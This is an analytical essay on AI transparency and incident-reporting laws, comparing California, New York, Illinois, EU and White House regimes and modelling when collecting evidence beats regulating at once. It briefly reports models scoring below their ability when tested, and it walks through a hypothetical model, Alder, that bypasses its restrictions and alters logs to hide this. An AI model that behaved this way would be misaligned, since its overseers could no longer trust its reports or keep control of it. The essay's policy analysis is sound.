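# Transparency and reporting mandates as tools for generating evidence about AI risk

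## What does it mean to regulate in order to learn?

Transparency and reporting mandates are laws that require companies to publish information about their products, or report it to a government, while leaving most decisions about those products to the companies. Several jurisdictions now have such laws for the most advanced AI. The best known is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, summarise how they assessed each new model and notify the state of certain serious incidents.

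Transparency and reporting laws may reassure the public, help customers choose, or give legislators information they lack today and need to decide whether stricter rules are necessary and to write them. Regulating to learn means using legal duties to publish or report mainly for that last purpose, with few direct limits on conduct. A legislature that does this is betting that the disclosures will contain good enough evidence to base a rule on, and that somebody will then write the rule.

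### Models, tests, frameworks and incidents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data, and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, but a developer can estimate beforehand how much computing power its training will take. Lawmakers have therefore tended to set thresholds by computing power. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the statute in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Computing power is a rough proxy. *California Just Passed the First U.S.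 Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and adapt their approach to the model. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare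 for governments, describes more serious problems. Models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and behave differently in the two, and in some experiments they have scored below their actual ability.

A safety framework is a published document that sets out how a developer will assess and manage severe risks from its models. It usually centers on an if-then commitment. For instance, if evaluations show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A model report, which developers often call a system card or model card, describes a particular model's capabilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. Readers would look there to see whether the developer followed its framework for that model.

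Incidents are events in which the development or use of AI has caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and safety systems in other industries often collect these as well. California law defines a narrow category, the critical safety incident, which covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms of specified kinds, along with cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such events can happen during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside its own company, before or without releasing it publicly. A count of incidents means little without a denominator, the total number of uses, runs or tests, because ten failures in a hundred runs is a far higher rate than ten in a hundred million.

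### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change fast, while evidence about their risks is slow to collect and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition of the same report gave a starker warning, which the California report quotes, that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible.

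Evidence about AI risk is slow to come, partly because results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens when millions of people use a model. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their internal evaluations turned out, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies have internal models more capable than any they offer the public. Governments also struggle to keep up, because the best systems improve from month to month and major legislation typically takes years.

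A duty to disclose changes who holds information, but it cannot improve a poor test. Its attraction is that a mistake does relatively little harm. A pointless disclosure rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a premature technical standard may commit a whole industry to the wrong safeguard. Much of the information already exists inside the companies, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so publishing it is cheaper than producing it afresh. Once it is public, officials can judge whether developers' own precautions reduce risk to an acceptable level or whether the state needs to intervene.

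This eases the dilemma but does not resolve it. While the evidence accumulates, models operate largely under precautions that their developers chose, and waiting could still allow a severe harm. The wait is longer where officials demand proof of danger before they will even require disclosure, a habit that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises.

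### Disclosure, testing and limits on conduct

We can distinguish three kinds of rule. A duty to disclose requires a developer to hand over information. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on generative AI, is almost purely of this kind, since it requires developers to publish information about their training data without restricting how they train. A duty to test requires a developer to find something out. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess their risks. A limit on conduct prohibits a developer from doing something or requires it to build something. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to be able to turn off the models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

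Legislators need more knowledge to write some kinds of rules than others. To require disclosure, they need to know which questions to ask. To require a test, they need some confidence that the test measures what matters. To limit conduct, they need a view on what is dangerous and which remedy works, and there is the least evidence about frontier models on those points.

In practice, disclosure rules can also influence conduct. Bommasani and colleagues expect that once safety measures are public and verified by outsiders, customers and the press will scrutinize developers that fall behind, creating a "race to the top". They also expect developers that can show compliance with good practice to face less legal risk, which gives them a reason to adopt it. But they concede that the effects of transparency are diffuse, indirect and hard to measure, so it is unclear how strong these pressures are.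 *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses nutrition labels to illustrate how hard disclosure requirements are to enforce. It also reports a worry among scholars that such requirements appeal to lawmakers because they are feasible and cheap, and may still give consumers no protection that they can act on. Some critics speak of "transparency washing".

The text of SB 53 goes beyond requiring reports. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state does not choose the safeguards, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, but it can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework. This may make a vague framework safer to publish than a precise one, and others would learn less from it.

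### From the veto to "trust but verify"

California adopted this approach after an earlier bill, SB 1047, failed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required identity checks on cloud computing customers and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

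Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The letter shows both sides of the evidence dilemma, since Newsom rejected a rule he thought ran ahead of the evidence but would not defend doing nothing until the evidence arrived.

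He turned to a working group, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. It released a draft in March 2025 and its final text, the California report, on June 17. The motto was "trust but verify". The group reasoned that developers understand their technology better than anyone else, so policy should start from what they know and disclose. Bodies that the developers do not control should then check their claims, and the group wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers to support that checking.

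Bommasani and colleagues had reason to think that voluntary openness fell short. They cited an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on what they told the public. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. To support the "verify" half, they pointed to tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies, which had insights into climate change that policymakers never fully received. They were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

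They also took a broad view of evidence, counting simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as well as observed harm. For example, people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. If only observed harm counted, regulating to learn would mean waiting for people to be hurt before collecting any evidence.

That July, several of the report's writers and other academics made a similar case for evidence-based AI policy in general. They argued that evidence should shape policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require disclosure to the public as well as to officials, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers whose good-faith tests breach a company's terms of service. They also saw promise in protocols that settle in advance how a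 government will respond if certain evidence appears. People can agree on such protocols even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear. Given the shared authorship, this is the same argument applied more broadly and should not count as independent support.

Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature credits the working group and says that voluntary reporting by developers had not been consistent or sufficient. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law's aim as generating evidence for future policies. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, as the Assembly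 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

### When evidence is good enough to use

Disclosure can produce many documents that do little to help lawmakers. The California report calls for information that is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable", which is a fair description of good disclosure. Usable evidence for a rule has to meet a somewhat different standard. It must be relevant to a decision, comparable, checkable, complete enough and timely enough to support the rule. Disclosures can easily fail any of these five tests. How much evidence is enough depends on the rule, since a ban needs firmer support than one more required line in a model report.

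- Relevance: the information bears on the decision at hand. Language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, Bengio and colleagues report, while their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models, so the scores would have been no guide for a rule on medical chatbots.
- Comparability: the same words and numbers mean the same thing across companies and over time. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues surveyed, a "High" risk rating at OpenAI called for security controls and safeguards, and at Meta it ruled out release altogether.
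- Checkability: somebody other than the developer can confirm the claim. As of early 2026 there were no standardised external audits of whether developers complied with their safety frameworks.
- Completeness: the information covers enough of what matters, including the awkward parts. Developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out, so a record of public releases alone would miss them.
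- Timeliness: the information arrives while the decision is still open. The yearly *International AI Safety Report* proved too slow for its subject, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain why they had to issue an early update.

The tests can conflict. An incident report that reaches officials within days will contain claims that nobody has had time to check. A benchmark that stays fixed for years allows clean comparisons between models until most of them score near the top, after which it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

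## What must AI developers now publish and report?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted disclosure laws for frontier AI. The European duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

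The state laws resemble one another because New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions. Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory research center at George Washington University, thinks the three were probably designed to fit together, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considers mandated transparency the right starting point for such a fast-moving technology.

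These laws may have passed because they were modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the states' most ambitious bills failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that already published a safety framework and system cards may therefore have little to add in public. The larger changes for such a company are that it must send confidential reports to the state and can be fined for ignoring its own framework.

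### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

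Both groups must publish a basic model report, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

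Nearly everything in the statute depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes discrimination, fraud by human users and harm to mental health, however many people they affect, unless they take one of those forms.

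A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

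California lets developers set their own thresholds and safeguards. The Assembly committee read the law as requiring a developer to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, so a framework with modest safeguards can comply. Much will depend on how the state applies the law, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces early on.

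A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is one of the more useful provisions for learning from the documents, because outsiders can compare the two versions and read the company's stated reason for a change such as loosening a safeguard. However, they may not be able to do this until after the change has taken effect.

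A developer must publish the model report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller frontier developer must give only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and need not report anything about risk. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The law sets no format for the summaries and does not require developers to describe how they elicited the model's capabilities, so two companies' reports can both comply without being comparable.

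The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A model that stays inside the company therefore never triggers a public report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Legislators had earlier planned to make such assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential.

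Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Critical safety incidents in California

The statute, in the copy that AGORA holds, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
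- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, where this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception can count as a reportable incident before anyone has suffered harm. Late amendments limited some of the other categories to events that result in harm, according to the committee's analysis. If someone stole the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it until the theft led to injury or death. This is a serious omission in a law meant to produce early evidence, because officials could learn from such a near miss.

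A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Developers may amend a report as they learn more. The statute does not require them to explain the cause, say what they changed afterward, or give a denominator such as the number of hours the model had run.

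Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law separately protects employees who raise concerns. All of these reports, and the summaries on internal use, are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Everyone else will see only "anonymized and aggregated information" in an annual report, which the office must produce beginning January 1, 2027. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers.

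Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

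### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is much closer to California's law than the earlier text was. It has the same thresholds, ten framework subjects, model report contents and four kinds of critical safety incident. But New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase missing from California's equivalent.

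New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. A developer there must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which may give a company more time to investigate whether an ambiguous event qualifies.

The larger difference is that New York has created a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that receives the reports and whose work large developers pay for. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file disclosing its owners, addresses and contacts. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The state had opened registration by November 2026, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*.

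New York's office can also write regulations. It may consider requiring further reports, including information from after an incident, if it decides they would help safety and transparency. In California, by contrast, the Legislature would have to change the statute to get a better incident report. New York's office will publish an annual report from January 2028, with recommended changes to the law. Penalties for large developers are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

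The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only one of the three laws that requires developers to pay an outsider to check them. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It follows New York's law on the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement and the size of the penalties. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Large developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to collect summaries from many companies but does not standardize the tests behind them.

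The Illinois law's duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The delay will matter little to companies that California already covers. Annual audits begin on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes away.

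In these audits, the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. If a company promised very little in its framework and did it, the audit should find it compliant. The audit does not cover the law's separate section on incident reporting, though an auditor would see whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents.

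The company must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state, too, is entitled only to a redacted copy. Even so, this is the first American law that will regularly make public an outsider's judgment of a developer's compliance.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than the American laws do and gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious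 incidents "without undue delay". The American laws mostly let companies decide what to assess.

Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

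The safety chapter commits signatories to a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report. They must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Model Report explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and it normally reaches the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The public receives much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, though the Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

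For serious incidents, the code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

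The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the root cause as far as the company knows it, and the company's response. An official designing a rule would learn far more from these reports than from California's short statement.

Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the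 market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal statute. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the launch.

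The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing that date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports the two requirements. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards on internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

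If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But none of the four goals requires the companies to publish anything, so the Accord could improve safety inside the six companies without giving legislators any information.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? | Does anyone check it? | Maximum penalty |
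|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, model report, internal-use summaries, critical safety incidents | Public website; Office of Emergency Services | Model report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Framework and model report, with redactions; otherwise annual totals | State reviews incident reports; no audit | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
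| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Public website; office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | As in California | State reviews incident reports; no audit | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus an audit report | Public website; emergency management agency; attorney general | Incidents as in New York; audit report within 30 days of receipt | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Annual outside audit of compliance; state reviews incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
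| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notification, framework, Model Report, serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Notification in two weeks; incidents in 2 to 15 days under the code | Training data summary; other summaries where necessary | AI Office can demand documents and test models; outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
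| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety team, outside auditor, control standards, board reviews | No reporting duty among the dated goals | December 31, 2026, and January 2027 | No publication among the dated goals | Auditors whom the companies hire | None |

### One model from training to an incident

Suppose a California company starts training a model called Alder in February 2028 and plans to use well over 10^26 operations to train it. The company has $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in all three states and Europe, and it has signed the European code.

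The company already has a framework on its website, and a single document can meet all three states' requirements. It also has disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois. No state requires it to announce this training run, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks because it knows from its own plans that Alder will exceed the EU threshold.

In June the company's engineers start using Alder to write software and run experiments. Every three months the company sends the three states a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of this use. Unless the company announces Alder, the public cannot learn from the American documents that it exists.

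Alder goes on sale in September. The company publishes a system card that summarizes its risk assessments and their results, with a machine-readable version of those summaries for Illinois. It sends the AI Office a longer Model Report, in which it argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. It also provides a summary of the training data for European readers.

On November 6 the engineers discover that the copy of Alder they use internally has been bypassing its restrictions and altering the logs to hide this. Nobody is hurt. In the three states, the company's duty to report the incident depends on whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge that. If it decides the same day that the deception does, it must report to New York and Illinois by November 9 and to California by November 21. If it reasonably concludes that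 the deception does not, it doesn't have to file an incident report in any of the three states. The European code probably doesn't require an incident report either, unless the tampering was part of a serious security breach, for instance if Alder had copied its weights to an outside server. But the company would have to update its Model Report if the discovery seriously weakened its argument that the risks were acceptable.

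The result would be reversed if a criminal used the public version of Alder to attack a hospital in France and one patient died. The company would have ten days to tell the AI Office, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation. It would probably not have to report to the American states, because one death is far below the threshold of 50 and an attack directed by a human would be hard to call a loss of control.

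In either case, the company's Illinois auditor would review how the company had followed its framework that year, and a redacted version of the findings would appear on the company's website. If the company reported the altered logs, the states would include the event in their January 2029 annual reports without naming Alder or the company.

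## When does collecting evidence first beat acting at once?

Officials in three American states will spend the next few years collecting reports while developers largely choose their own safeguards. Whether this is better than a strict rule today, or no rule at all, depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm occurs during the wait, and how well the reports help officials tell real dangers from false alarms. A small calculation shows how these factors trade off. Its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any actual AI risk.

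### An illustrative model

Suppose a risk is real with probability 0.2. If it is real and nobody acts, society will lose 100 units. A strict rule would prevent that whole loss but would cause a loss of 30 units whether or not the risk was real.

Acting now costs 30. Never acting costs 20 on average, because there is a one in five chance of a harm of 100. A legislature that had to choose today should therefore do nothing. If it could learn the truth instantly and for free, it would impose the rule only when the risk was real, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6. The difference, 14, is the value of perfect information, the most the legislature should pay to find out.

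Actual reports take time and contain errors. Let *s* be the probability that they reveal a real risk, *f* the probability that they raise a false alarm when there is no risk, and *d* the share of the loss that falls while the legislature waits. If the reports reveal a real risk, society suffers the early part of the loss and then pays for the rule, which comes to 30 + 100*d*. If they miss it, society loses the full 100. A false alarm costs 30 for a rule that nobody needed. Writing *p* for the probability that the risk is real, the expected cost of learning first is:

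*p*[*s*(30 + 100*d*) + (1 − *s*)100] + (1 − *p*)*f*(30)

Suppose 30% of the loss occurs during the wait and the false alarm rate is 10%. If the reports catch half of real risks, learning first has an expected cost of 18.4. That is only 1.6 less than never acting, or about a ninth of what perfect knowledge would be worth, so the reporting system has to cost less than 1.6 to run. If the reports catch only 30% of real risks, the expected cost is 20, the same as never acting, and the reporting system is worth nothing. If they catch fewer than 30%, the system does harm, because the unnecessary rules cost more than the useful ones save.

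With this much delay, reports are worth waiting for only if they are more than three times as likely to indicate a danger when it is real as when it is not. Even reports that detect half of real risks lose all their value once 46% of the loss occurs during the wait.

The answer also changes with the probability of the risk. In the table, the other numbers stay the same and reports are assumed to catch half of real risks.

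| Probability that the risk is real | Never acting | Acting now | Learning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 10.7 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 18.4 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 26.1 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 33.8 |

Collecting evidence first has the lowest expected loss only when the estimated risk is between about 13% and 35%. A legislator who puts the risk at 5% has no use for these reports, and one who puts it at 50% should vote for the strict rule today.

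The size of the loss matters in a similar way. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 and the same 0.2 probability, learning first would cost about 135, while acting now would still cost 30. The case for waiting is therefore weakest where the possible loss is largest, which is awkward for laws like California's SB 53 that cover only catastrophic risks. But the comparison assumes that the strict rule works. If a rule written without the evidence prevented only half the loss, acting now would cost 130, only slightly less than waiting for the evidence and then writing a fully effective rule. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is therefore about whether anyone knows enough today to write a rule that would help.

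### Strategic reports and early safeguards

The companies that write the reports have a stake in the rule, but the model treats their reports as neutral measurements. A company that expects a candid report to lead to an expensive rule has a reason to look less hard or write less plainly, so the reports may be least reliable when the rule matters most.

In the model, the legislature must also choose between acting and learning, when in practice it could do some of both. Suppose a cheap, modest safeguard halved the harm during the wait. It would save 15 units if the risk is real, or 3 on average, nearly twice what the reports save. On these numbers, adopting the safeguard early would be worth more than the reporting system.

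In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a policy of this combined kind. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. Both scaling and waiting reveal information about the technology's dangers. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it either gains more than society does if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. They prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping the technology's growth in each period and adjusting the cap as new evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to know how the company learns. If the company goes slower than the cap, it does so to keep the option of stopping on bad news, and this caution also benefits society.

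The regulator needs a measure of scale it can observe and enforce, and it has to work out the right cap from what it knows. None of the three state laws contains such a cap, but they produce some of the information a regulator would need to adjust one.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In the illustrative model, a late rule stops the remaining harm completely. Some harm is permanent, though, and so are some of the costs of a rule, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the permanence of both. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows that permanent costs are a reason to wait, while permanent harm is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. For example, a power company that has installed scrubbers cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time even if emissions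 fall sharply.

Economists disagree about whether irreversibility usually favors acting early or waiting. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, argues that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage, which favors weaker early policy. A chapter on climate policy in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping favor early action. Evidence about AI arrives slowly and the technology changes fast, which weakens the case for waiting.

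For AI, much depends on where the evidence comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about a possible disaster simply as time passes, however widely people use the technology, and that some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back if the disaster comes. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up once society is fairly sure no disaster will come. They also find that a technology that improves faster may need to be adopted more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. Even if regulators can distinguish between industries only crudely, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen may help.

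Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that first assumption and reaches a different conclusion. He assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 3 per period. Using it in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether it is harmful, and the 60% chance of keeping the benefit in the second period is worth 0.6. Fast adoption is therefore worthwhile, provided that society can stop using the technology if it proves harmful. If society cannot stop, Gans finds that an optimist should adopt more slowly, while a pessimist may still want some early use to learn about the harms.

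Disclosure laws draw evidence both from tests before release, which Gans calls lab learning, and from reports of incidents during use. His argument for speed is quite strong for a chatbot that its developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw in an afternoon. It is much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Why a high bar for evidence neglects some risks

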